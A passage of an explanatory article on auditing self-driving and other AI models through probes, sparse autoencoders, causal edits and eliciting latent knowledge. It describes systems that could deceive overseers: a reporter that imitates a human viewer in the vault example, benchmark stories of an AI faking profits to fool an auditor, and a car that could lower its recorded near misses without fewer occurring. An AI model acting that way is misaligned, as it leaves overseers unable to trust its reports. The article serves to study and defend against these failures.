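Waymo published an outline of its software in December 2025. A Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, while a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead, which may be a reason to turn round even if the lanes are clear. Both feed their output to a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a map and generates paths for the car.

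The components exchange learned embeddings, and the system also produces explicit representations of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. During training, corrections pass back through the whole system, so the embeddings take whatever form leads to better driving. In defense of this approach, Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list enough variables to make a good driver.

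People can inspect the explicit objects and road elements, the predicted movements of other road users, and the proposed paths. They can test each component separately, for example by checking whether the encoder found every object known to be in a scene. They can't inspect the embeddings this way. A faint trace could alter the embeddings, and through them the car's path, without producing an entry in the list of objects. The trace beside the bus did produce an entry, which is why Dolgov could find it in the log.

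A separate safety system, which Waymo calls a validation layer, checks the proposed paths. Waymo's outline suggests that this layer relies on the explicit objects and road elements. If those come from the same encoder that feeds the World Decoder, the check would also miss any pedestrian the encoder missed. The outline doesn't specify whether they do, what the layer's exact rules are, how often it rejects a path, or how much the choice of path depends on the embeddings rather than the explicit objects.

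The car runs a smaller "student" model, which Waymo trains to reproduce the performance of a large "teacher" model that is too big to run on board. The two have similar structures, but an explanation of the teacher's decision may not hold for the student, because two networks can choose the same path for different reasons.

Tesla has chosen a design with fewer explicit intermediate outputs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, from version 12 onwards, as a single neural network from the cameras to the vehicle's controls that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Engineers can inspect the camera images that go in and the driving commands that come out. The sensing gap is smaller than with lidar because people can look at the same images, but the reading gap is wider because the design doesn't require a list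 of objects between image and action.

A single network can have additional outputs, such as objects to display on the driver's screen. But if the network's driving does not depend on those outputs, it may brake for a pedestrian that the screen does not show. Understanding AI reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the company's earlier modular system was much easier to debug. He said Tesla had moved away from it because human values proved so hard to write as code.

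The contrast between the companies may be smaller than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and its British competitor Wayve play down how modular their systems are. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the outlet found no details of how it works. Outsiders also have to guess at Tesla's layout. Nebot and Berrio Perez say only that the latest version "potentially" combines several models. For now, Waymo's account gives an investigator more to ask for, but neither company has shown how its software turned a particular faint signal into an action.

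### World models in the car and in the simulator

Waymo calls the foundation model behind both its driving software and its simulator a world model, so readers cannot tell from the name whether a given model runs in the car. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as one whose predictions help a robot act, so generating plausible video is not enough. A planner in the car and a simulator at headquarters can both meet this definition.

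A world model running in a car has to finish its prediction before the car needs to act. Many models that generate images of the future refine them over several steps, which is too slow for real-time driving, so Li and colleagues predict coarse grids instead. The Waymo World Model of February 2026 generates camera and lidar data for simulation. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D scenes, and Waymo's engineers can use it to simulate rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

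A car can also run part of a world model without predicting any futures. A system like DreamerV3 would imagine futures only during training, although its actor would still need the encoder and the memory on the road. *DriveFuture* (2026) describes most earlier latent models for driving as using predictions mainly as training targets. If a car running one of those models brakes, its log may contain no prediction that explains why. The DriveFuture system feeds its predicted future to the path planner while the car drives.

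A realistic simulation doesn't fill that gap. Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better-looking predictions do not necessarily make driving safer, and that errors build up as a model predicts further ahead. Waymo can replay a recorded drive with different actions, such as going ahead instead of yielding, to test whether they would have been safe. If the simulated sensors behave like real ones, a replay of the encounter with the bus could show what would have happened had the car not slowed. But the replay would include the pedestrian from the start, so it could not show whether the car had good reason to infer that someone was there.

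## What people can read from the model's internal representation

If the car beside the bus had good reason to infer a pedestrian, that reason is in the latent representation it computed at the time. Engineers can decode the representation into a picture, train a probe to read one quantity from it, break it down into recurring features, or edit it and see whether the car's action changes. Only editing directly tests what caused an action, but engineers usually need one of the other methods to find what to edit.

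### Decoding the state into a map or an image

Engineers train a decoder on recorded scenes to turn the latent representation into a picture that matches a known target, such as a labelled map, the lidar returns or the camera image. Zeng and Dong list driving models that decode into video, lidar points or three-dimensional occupancy, which marks each block of space as filled or empty. Most of the models they list under planning produce a path or a driving command, and any picture is a by-product.

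A decoded map can be almost entirely correct and still omit a pedestrian. A map of a 64 m square in half-metre cells has 16,384 cells, and a pedestrian fills perhaps two of them, so a decoder that leaves out a lone pedestrian can still label 99.99% of the cells correctly. A decoder also learns what streets usually look like, so it may draw a person who isn't there, for example beside a stopped bus because many training scenes had one there. Even an accurate map shows only what the representation contains, and the planner may not use that information.

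### Probes

A probe is a small model that engineers train to read one named quantity from a latent representation. To build one for hidden pedestrians, they could collect the representations from many recorded moments beside stopped buses and label each by whether somebody stepped out in the next two seconds. They leave the driving network unchanged and fit a weighted sum,

*ŷ* = *w* · *z* + *b*,

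where *z* is the representation and the weights *w* and the constant *b* bring *ŷ* as close as possible to the labels. For a measured quantity such as speed, engineers usually report R² on recordings that the probe has not seen. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

Engineers can build a probe only for a quantity someone has named, so they won't build one for a pattern that the car responds to but nobody has thought of. A poor score also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or the engineers may have attached the probe in the wrong place. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested six places in DreamerV3. Only one of them, the full probability distribution from which the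 model draws *z*ₜ, passed the tests at all four stages of training. The drawn sample and the memory *h*ₜ both failed. An engineer who had probed only the memory would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the information.

A good probe score can also mislead. Hidden pedestrians are more common near stopped buses, so a carelessly trained probe may learn to detect the bus instead of the pedestrian. Engineers can rule this out by testing the probe only on scenes that contain a stopped bus. Even then, the driving network may not use the information the probe detects. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) cites earlier control experiments in support of this point.

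Probe scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model performs. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares models on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Four of them had almost the same probe score for the state of the scene, an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. A fifth model, whose representation had collapsed, had a much lower score of −6.14 and succeeded 2% of the time.

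One possible reason is that a model can represent the present correctly and still predict the effects of actions badly. Vakalis tested this on Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three trained versions of LeWorldModel, the simple JEPA model by Maes and colleagues. A probe predicted the runner's current speed from the representation with an R² of 0.58 to 0.61. Vakalis then started the simulator and the model from the same state, gave both the same small changes in motor commands, and compared the effects on speed five steps later.

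The probe detected the commands' real effects in the simulator only weakly, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.20. For the effects the model predicted, R² fell to between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than assuming the commands had no effect. The representation as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part of the change that corresponded to speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

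This severe failure did not appear in five versions of another model, PreJEPA, whose predicted effects scored close to zero where the real ones scored 0.39. It appeared in one of three training runs on a second task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. In every case, the model's predicted outcomes were less accurate than the probe's readings of the real ones. The experiments covered one quantity per task and did not test whether planning suffered. If a car's model had the same fault, a probe could correctly detect a pedestrian behind the bus while the model wrongly predicted how much slowing down would help.

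### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features without anyone naming them first. It is trained on a large collection of latent representations, and it learns a dictionary *D* of features and approximates each representation *z* as *Dc*. Most of the numbers in *c* are zero, so the output for each scene is a short list of active features. People then have to name the features, usually by looking at the scenes that activate each one most strongly.

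Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied the method to two camera-based driving planners, GTRS and iPad. Both score candidate paths, as WoTE does, but neither is a world model. For GTRS, they chose 256 features, with at most 64 active at a time. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene that feature was highly active but counted against the planner's choice to go straight, so the fact that a feature is active doesn't show that it supported the choice.

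They also removed inputs one at a time. Removing iPad's rear camera left the features unchanged, which suggests the planner had learned to drive without it.

Motzkus and Bernhard don't expect to be able to name every feature. Their autoencoder also loses information that can matter. It reproduced 99.5% of the variance in GTRS's representation, but the planner's driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496 when it used the reconstruction. The missing 0.5% could easily include a faint trace of feet.

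### Editing the state and watching the action

In a causal edit, engineers pick a feature or direction in the representation that they suspect affects the model's action. They remove it, strengthen it or replace it with its value from another scene, then run the rest of the network and record how the action changes. Suppose they erase the direction that a probe uses to detect the hidden pedestrian. If the car no longer slows down, that is evidence that the network used that direction. If the car still slows down, the network may not use that direction, or it may get the same information from elsewhere in the representation.

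*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* points out that the edit has to be selective. An edit that also damages unrelated parts of the state may change the action for that reason alone. Making a random edit of the same size is a simple check.

In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero in every scene. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the 0.524 of the original planner without the autoencoder. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, while the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the edited planner drove more cautiously. This is good evidence that the features influenced the driving, but they were selected for their effect on the planner's scores rather than for any meaning in the scene, so the experiment doesn't show what the features represent.

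Large video models are harder to edit because they spread simple facts over many numbers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) examines two of them, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. An object's direction of motion occupies tens of separate components, and changing it means editing dozens of dimensions. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a way to edit physical concepts in a VideoMAE encoder while it runs, without retraining it.

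### When a representation has to match the world

All these methods would be easier if training guaranteed that the representation matched the real quantities in the scene. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves such a guarantee for one kind of JEPA under strict conditions.

They suppose that the world has true variables *s*, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and that some unknown process turns them into images. An encoder turns the images into a representation *r*. The variables are identifiable if successful training must recover them, apart from simple ambiguities. Klindt and colleagues prove linear identifiability, which here means

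*r* = *Qs*,

where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The representation then contains the true variables and nothing else, although each number in it may mix several of them.

The proof assumes that the variables are independent of one another, that their overall distribution doesn't change over time, and that each one changes by a predictable amount plus random noise. It also assumes that the variables follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, and that the representation has as many numbers as the world has variables. Training uses pairs of observations from neighbouring moments, whose true variables are related by

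*s*′ = *ρs* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*.

Here *η* is fresh Gaussian noise and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments. LeJEPA trains the encoder to make the two representations as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian, which prevents collapse.

To see why this favours a linear result, split each number in *r* into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares of the variance *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, … that add up to 1. The correlation between the two moments is then

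*w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*ρ*² + *w*₃*ρ*³ + …

Because *ρ* is below 1, its higher powers are smaller, so the sum is largest when the representation is entirely linear. The advantage can be small. With *ρ* = 0.9, a representation that is 10% quadratic reaches a correlation of 0.891 instead of 0.9, so training has to come very close to the optimum to remove the quadratic part.

Klindt and colleagues also bound the error when training is imperfect. If *δ* measures how far training falls short of the best possible similarity and *ε* how far the representation's covariance is from the ideal, the average squared error is at most *D* + (*ε* + *D*)², where *D* = *δ*/(2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)). They prove that, within this class of worlds, only Gaussian variables give the linear guarantee. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given.

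They tested the theory on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, R² reached 0.95. When they then trained the encoder on 10,000 episodes of a reinforcement learning policy moving the arm towards goals, R² never exceeded 0.5.

The score that fell from 0.95 to 0.5 measures how well the joint angles predict the representation. A probe works in the other direction and predicts the joint angles from the representation. With random angles, the probe also scored 0.95. With the goal-directed data, it scored 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other when the paired images were eight frames apart. Much of the information was therefore still readable, although the representation also varied in ways that the joint angles did not linearly explain. When the images were one frame apart, the scores were 0.71 and −0.03, so a linear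 probe could not read the second joint.

The goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, the two joints moved with different correlations, and the angles wrapped around at the joints' limits, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from pursuing a goal. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through something close to a random walk, which is feasible for a simulated arm but not for a car in traffic.

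Driving data would break the assumptions too. A car's speed depends on the distance to the car ahead, and whether a person is standing behind a bus is a yes-or-no fact, which doesn't follow a bell curve. Nobody knows how many variables describe a street, either. When Klindt and colleagues gave the representation too few numbers, it kept some variables almost intact and lost most of the rest, and they leave open which ones it keeps. Even a perfect result would have an unknown rotation, so engineers would need labelled examples to find the direction that corresponds to "pedestrian".

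### What language models have that driving models lack

Researchers can read a language model more directly because its final layer turns internal numbers into scores for words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses that link to read earlier layers. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an internal state affects the words the model may produce at that point or later, averaged over a thousand texts. For a single state, the lens ranks the words that the state makes more likely, whether or not the model goes on to produce them.

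In one test, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed that word. The researchers then replaced the part of the model's internal state linked to "Soccer" with an equally large part linked to "Rugby" and left the rest unchanged. The model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

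Gurnee and colleagues split the model's broader representation of each concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The readable part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore finds the part that controls what the model can report, but leaves most of the internal activity unread. In its basic form, it also covers only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one.

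The argument that sensor-based models are harder to audit starts from this difference. A model trained only on sensor data and driving produces a path or a steering command. If engineers applied the same calculation to it, they would learn that a certain internal state tends to lead to braking, which they could already see from the car's behavior. Nothing in the training ties that state to the word "pedestrian". A safety rule such as "keep away from people" is easy to read, but if the software applies it to latent representations, somebody still has to verify which of them stand for people. Retraining can also rearrange the representations and make earlier readings useless.

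Readable structure may already exist in these models without researchers having the tool to find it. Language models had the structure that the Jacobian lens exposes before anyone invented the lens. *LpWM* (2026) gives some support for this view. It describes a JEPA world model whose training favours representations with many zeros. The positions of the non-zero numbers indicate the kind of motion under way, and their sizes describe the state within that motion. This structure also helped with planning. On the PushT task, the sparse model's success rate was up to 57% higher than the ordinary version's when both used predictors of intermediate size.

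The evidence currently favours the first argument, because nobody has done the equivalent of the word swaps in a driving world model by changing "pedestrian" to "empty road" in its latent state and showing that the car acts accordingly. But language models have this advantage more because they output words than because they lack sensors. If a car's software also outputs a list of labelled objects, as Waymo's does, engineers could trace those labels back into the representation in much the same way, though this would help most with objects on the list. Training a system to describe its own state in words is a different approach, with its own difficulties.

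### A cue that nobody could find in an X-ray

Tools that name a model's internal states are of limited use if people have no name for the cue the model uses. In the best-studied case, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believed to be impossible.

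The team used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images, and smaller sets of other scans. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collection used in training, 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other collections, and 0.81 on mammograms.

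They then looked for the cue the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. To test whether bone density was responsible, they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, but the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. The networks also worked when trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment.

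Degrading the images did not isolate the cue either. When the team filtered out fine detail, performance fell sharply only once the images were badly blurred. When it filtered out coarse structure instead, the networks still worked on images that its radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. The networks usually performed almost as well on one ninth of an image as on the whole. When the team covered the areas that saliency maps marked as most important to the prediction, the AUC dropped but remained at 0.67 or more.

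Gichoya and colleagues say in their summary that the networks did not rely on proxies for race, but in their discussion they acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible. One of their results supports the more cautious statement. A network trained on data in which every group had the same distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. But balancing data this way often means discarding images, which could itself lower the score, so the result is hard to interpret.

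The networks were also trained to predict race. Their success shows that the images contain information about race, much as a good probe score shows that a latent representation contains the information being probed for, but not that a network trained to detect disease uses it. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic networks do use it, citing earlier findings that the accuracy of these networks differs between racial groups. A causal edit could test this by erasing the information from a diagnostic network and checking whether its diagnoses change. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that the information can be erased cleanly, because they found it in every image region they examined.

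Later work on heart ultrasound points to a more ordinary explanation. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. Further experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from known characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. A network can therefore seem to have found an unknown sign of race when it has combined several familiar ones. This doesn't establish what the X-ray networks used, because ultrasound videos are different from X-rays.

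## Why it is hard to train a system to report what it knows

Engineers could train the software to answer questions such as "Is somebody behind the bus?" instead of decoding the car's internal numbers from outside. But training requires correct answers, and when the car slowed down, nobody on board could have supplied one.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, describes the general problem. It doesn't formally define what a model knows, but roughly, a model knows a fact if something in its computation reliably tracks that fact and this improves its predictions. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the model to report such facts when people can't check them.

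### The vault and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and makes the camera go on showing a diamond. People would approve both, because the videos look the same. But the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict the second video correctly.

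Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in words. People train it on scenes they fully understand and hope that it also answers truthfully in scenes they don't. Two different kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in that training. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's state and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

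Both reporters have to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | Label from a person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft with a fake picture, which later rips | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft with a fake picture, which holds | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

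The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, where the label is wrong. If people include that case in the training data, they penalise the translator for answering correctly. If they leave it out, both reporters fit the data equally well, and nobody can say in advance which one training will produce. More labels of the same kind don't help, because a human simulator predicts them perfectly by construction.

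### When the categories do not match

The translator also has to match the predictor's categories to the ones people use. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, a simple lookup can convert that into terms like "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". But a network trained only to predict well may use categories that people have no words for. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes mapping between the predictor's model of the world and people's as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues were less sure, and said it could account for 50% of the remaining problem or 5%.

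A car's network might have no category for a hidden pedestrian but have one for places from which something is likely to enter the lane, which would cover a child, a dog and a rolling ball. The car could drive well with that category, but a reporter that had to answer "Is it a pedestrian?" would be guessing. This mismatch is much milder than the ones Christiano and colleagues fear, because "something may come out here" is ordinary English and a driver who heard it would know most of what matters.

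### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test a training method by looking for any possible situation in which it would produce the human simulator. If they find even one, however unlikely, they reject the method.

One idea is to let the person who plans the tampering write the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws and this person exploits one of them. Someone who only watches the video may never think of that flaw, so a reporter that imitates such a viewer gets answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for all hundred flaws still answers correctly, and fails only later, when the AI system uses a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

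Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation. In the case of the picture that rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft will happen, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the picture will rip. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the thief controls the camera, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still uncertain, so the simulator can answer sooner than the translator.

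In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000, and published counterexamples to all the main families. One family relied on continuity. For example, a thief might put up the fake picture faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps, but this may penalise the translator too, depending on how the predictor encodes facts. If it stores them as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the sentence but reverses its meaning, which makes the translator's answers look erratic.

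These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold for AI systems far more capable than any that existed, and Christiano put the chance that such a guarantee is possible at about 50%. A carmaker could settle for a method that works on nearly all streets, provided it could measure how often the method fails.

### What experiments have found

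Researchers can test a version of the vault problem called measurement tampering, in which a system manipulates several measurements to indicate success when the task has failed. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of text examples for this purpose. One set consists of short programs that simulate the diamond story. Each program checks the vault for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in its description. In some programs all three checks succeed although the diamond is gone, because a hard rock has replaced it and other code has overwritten the remaining two checks.

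The team trained language models to predict the results of the checks, then tried to extract from them whether the diamond was really there. The methods could use reliable labels only from simple programs, where the checks are always right. One method trained a probe on cases where the checks disagreed, since disagreement is a sign of interference.

The results varied between sets. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's text, none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but its summary table shows all four nearly matching it. Another set contains stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target but may deceive the auditor instead. On these, probes trained only on the easy, reliable cases did worse than chance at telling real successes from faked ones. In the set closest to everyday engineering, the task is to judge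 whether a program that passes its tests is correct. One faulty program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique clearly improved on the baselines in this set.

A car's lidar, its radar and an oncoming vehicle can all wrongly detect a person where there is only a shiny wheel hub. Nobody has tampered with the sensors, but the data have the same form as if someone had, because every measurement indicates a person who isn't there.

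Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had more success with probes trained on easy cases. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, the model learned to accept Bob's sums when the first digit was one too high. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

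The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the difference between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors (0.53) and one trained on Alice's correct answers (0.87). A separate detector flagged internal activity unlike that on Alice's easy questions, which could identify a suspect answer but not supply the right one. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95.

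These models may be unusually easy to read, because the fine-tuning only slightly changed networks that already held much of the relevant knowledge. Probes on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's false output. In one model, varying the wording of the questions reduced the average share recovered from 63% to 41%.

Other methods try to avoid using labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task at which language models far outperform people, the method reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on true labels, while human labellers reached about 60%. It failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

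In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that such successes come from convenient test data. They made the data harder by adding features more prominent than the truth, by making one answer far more common than the other, and by including questions with no definite answer. No technique, with or without easy labelled examples, performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining techniques helped only partly. For instance, most methods meant to sort political statements by factual correctness sorted them by political leaning instead.

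All three difficulties are common on the road. A stopped bus is far more prominent in the data than the faint returns from somebody's feet. Scenes in which nobody steps out are far more common than scenes in which somebody does, and some traces are too weak to settle the question. Nobody has yet run the equivalent tests on a driving model, so these results are useful for deciding what to check but not for predicting what the checks would find.

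Without special training, models often fail to report information they have. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a test that altered language models' answers as the models were writing them. In all 19 models, the text after the change became more surprising by the model's own probabilities, yet almost none reported any tampering. When a model did mention the oddity, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo or a joke. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing.

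### Labels that arrive later

Unlike the thief, pedestrians rarely try to stay hidden. Many hidden pedestrians step into view a second or two after the car slows down, so engineers can use the later log to label the moment it slowed, as they would for a hidden-pedestrian probe. These labels cover the cases that people in the car couldn't judge at the time. Christiano and colleagues agree that true labels of this kind would favour the translator over a reporter that imitates an observer.

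They would not completely solve the problem. A reporter could still learn to predict what an engineer will later find in the log, much like the tireless watcher. It would answer "yes" for a pedestrian who is about to step out and "no" for one who is going to stay behind the bus. The "no" is wrong, but fairly harmless for a driver. The error is more serious if the second pedestrian stayed there only because the car slowed down.

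Later events can also show that the system's answer was right without showing that its reason was right. If the lidar trace came from a wheel hub and a person happened to walk out anyway, the log would still record a success.

### How prevention hides its own evidence

When a car brakes early and nothing happens, the log fits several histories. Nobody was there, or somebody was there and walked off behind the bus, or somebody saw the car slow down and waited. Only the first is a false alarm, but an engineer who labels every uneventful slowdown "no hazard" treats them all as one. Statisticians call data censored when the process that collects them hides some of the outcomes. Here the car's own caution does the hiding. (A driver on board faces the same ambiguity.)

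Suppose a fleet slows down 1,000 times for faint traces beside buses, and a person is really there in 100 of those cases. If 60 of the 100 later come into view, the log contains 60 confirmed hazards and 940 apparent false alarms. Let *p* be the true share of slowdowns with a person behind them, *c* the chance that a person who is there comes into view, and *s* the share that the log confirms. Ignoring coincidences,

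*s* = *p* × *c*.

With *p* = 10% and *c* = 60%, the confirmed share in the log is only 6%. Now suppose an update makes the cars slow down earlier and leave more room, so that only 20 of the 100 people come into view. The confirmed share falls to 2%, although the software's detections are as good as before. If engineers then retrain on these labels, they teach the network to ignore correct traces, and a reporter trained on the same labels would learn to answer "nobody there". The damage could go unnoticed until the cars drove less cautiously and started encountering people they used to avoid.

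The simplest precaution is to label uneventful slowdowns "unknown" instead of "no". If engineers can also measure *c* on a sample of streets, they can recover *p* by dividing *s* by *c*, as long as *c* is about the same on other streets. Having the cars skip some slowdowns at random would also remove the censoring, but that experiment would put pedestrians at risk.

### What replay and extra sensors can recover

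If a pedestrian stepped out, an engineer can replay the scene in simulation without the slowdown to estimate whether the car would have hit them and how hard. The engineer has to assume how the person would have reacted to a faster car. If nobody appeared, the engineer must decide whether to place a simulated person behind the bus, and that decision determines the result. Replay can therefore help estimate the harm of overriding a correct slowdown, but not how many slowdowns are correct.

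Extra sensors can provide the answer that replay can't. Once a car has passed the bus, its side and rear sensors can often see the far side. Three seconds after the slowdown, someone walking at 1.4 m/s has moved about 4 m, so the label is approximate but much better than none. A second car coming the other way or a camera at the bus stop would give a better label. These sensors need to cover only enough streets to train the reporter and measure *c*, although engineers would then have to check that the reporter works on streets without them.

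Christiano and colleagues doubt that adding sensors is a lasting solution, because a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool all of them. This is a minor concern for a car that merely slows down beside a bus. It is a greater concern if engineers train the car to minimise the near misses that its own sensors record, since the car could then improve its score by taking paths where it records fewer near misses, even if no fewer occur. Cameras that aren't used to calculate the score would help to reveal this.

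Recordings from cars with human drivers offer another way to avoid the censoring. If such a car carries the same sensors, engineers can run the new software on its log and find the moments when the software would have slowed the car down. This method suits hidden hazards particularly well, because a driver who can't see a person has no reason to brake for them, so the log shows what happened without the intervention. But hidden hazards are rare. If a person steps out at one bus in a thousand, 100,000 recorded passes yield only about a hundred examples, and fewer if drivers slow down near buses out of habit.

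Extra sensors cannot confirm some hazards, because they record what people did and not what they would have done. A self-driving car may drop back because the driver in the next lane seems about to swerve. If that driver then stays in lane, perhaps because the gap has removed the reason to swerve, an overhead camera will record two cars driving normally.

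## What explanations tell the operator, and whether they are true

When a car drops back or brakes for no visible reason, a dashboard message can give the driver an explanation. The message may be wrong because the hazard doesn't exist, or because the hazard exists but didn't cause the braking. An explanation is faithful if it states what caused the system's action, not just a plausible cause. If the software brakes because it has mistaken a shadow for a stopped lorry, "stopped lorry ahead" is a faithful explanation, even though the road is empty. If a dog happens to run out at the same moment, "dog ahead" is a useful warning but an unfaithful explanation.

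### A planner that works through named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, builds faithfulness into the planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and Nature published the work on 2 September 2026.

They began with a planner that scores candidate paths, as WoTE does. It turns the scene into a latent representation *z*, and its last layer *R* turns *z* into a score, *r* = *R*(*z*). Nobody can read *z*, so nobody can tell why one path scored higher than another. CW-Net replaces the last layer with a classifier *C*, which turns *z* into a list of named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new scoring function *R*′, which uses only that list:

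*r*′ = *R*′(*C*(*z*)).

A planner can ignore whatever a probe reads from its representation. CW-Net's planner can't ignore the concepts, because *R*′ has no other input.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples and designed the new network to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, says the difference in driving capability is less than 1%.

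The guarantee applies to the new planner, not to the one it imitates. An explanation of one network may not hold for the other, as with Waymo's teacher and student models. If the original planner is driving and CW-Net only runs alongside it, CW-Net's explanation is a good guess about why the original planner acted as it did.

Even when CW-Net is driving, a concept's value can carry more information than its name. Suppose "close to cyclist" is 0.81 for a lone cyclist and 0.84 when a pedestrian is standing next to the cyclist. *R*′ could learn to brake harder at 0.84, but the driver would see "close to cyclist" both times, with no mention of the pedestrian. Researchers call this leakage. One test for it is to round every concept to yes or no and check whether the car still drives the same way.

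### Three cases on the test track

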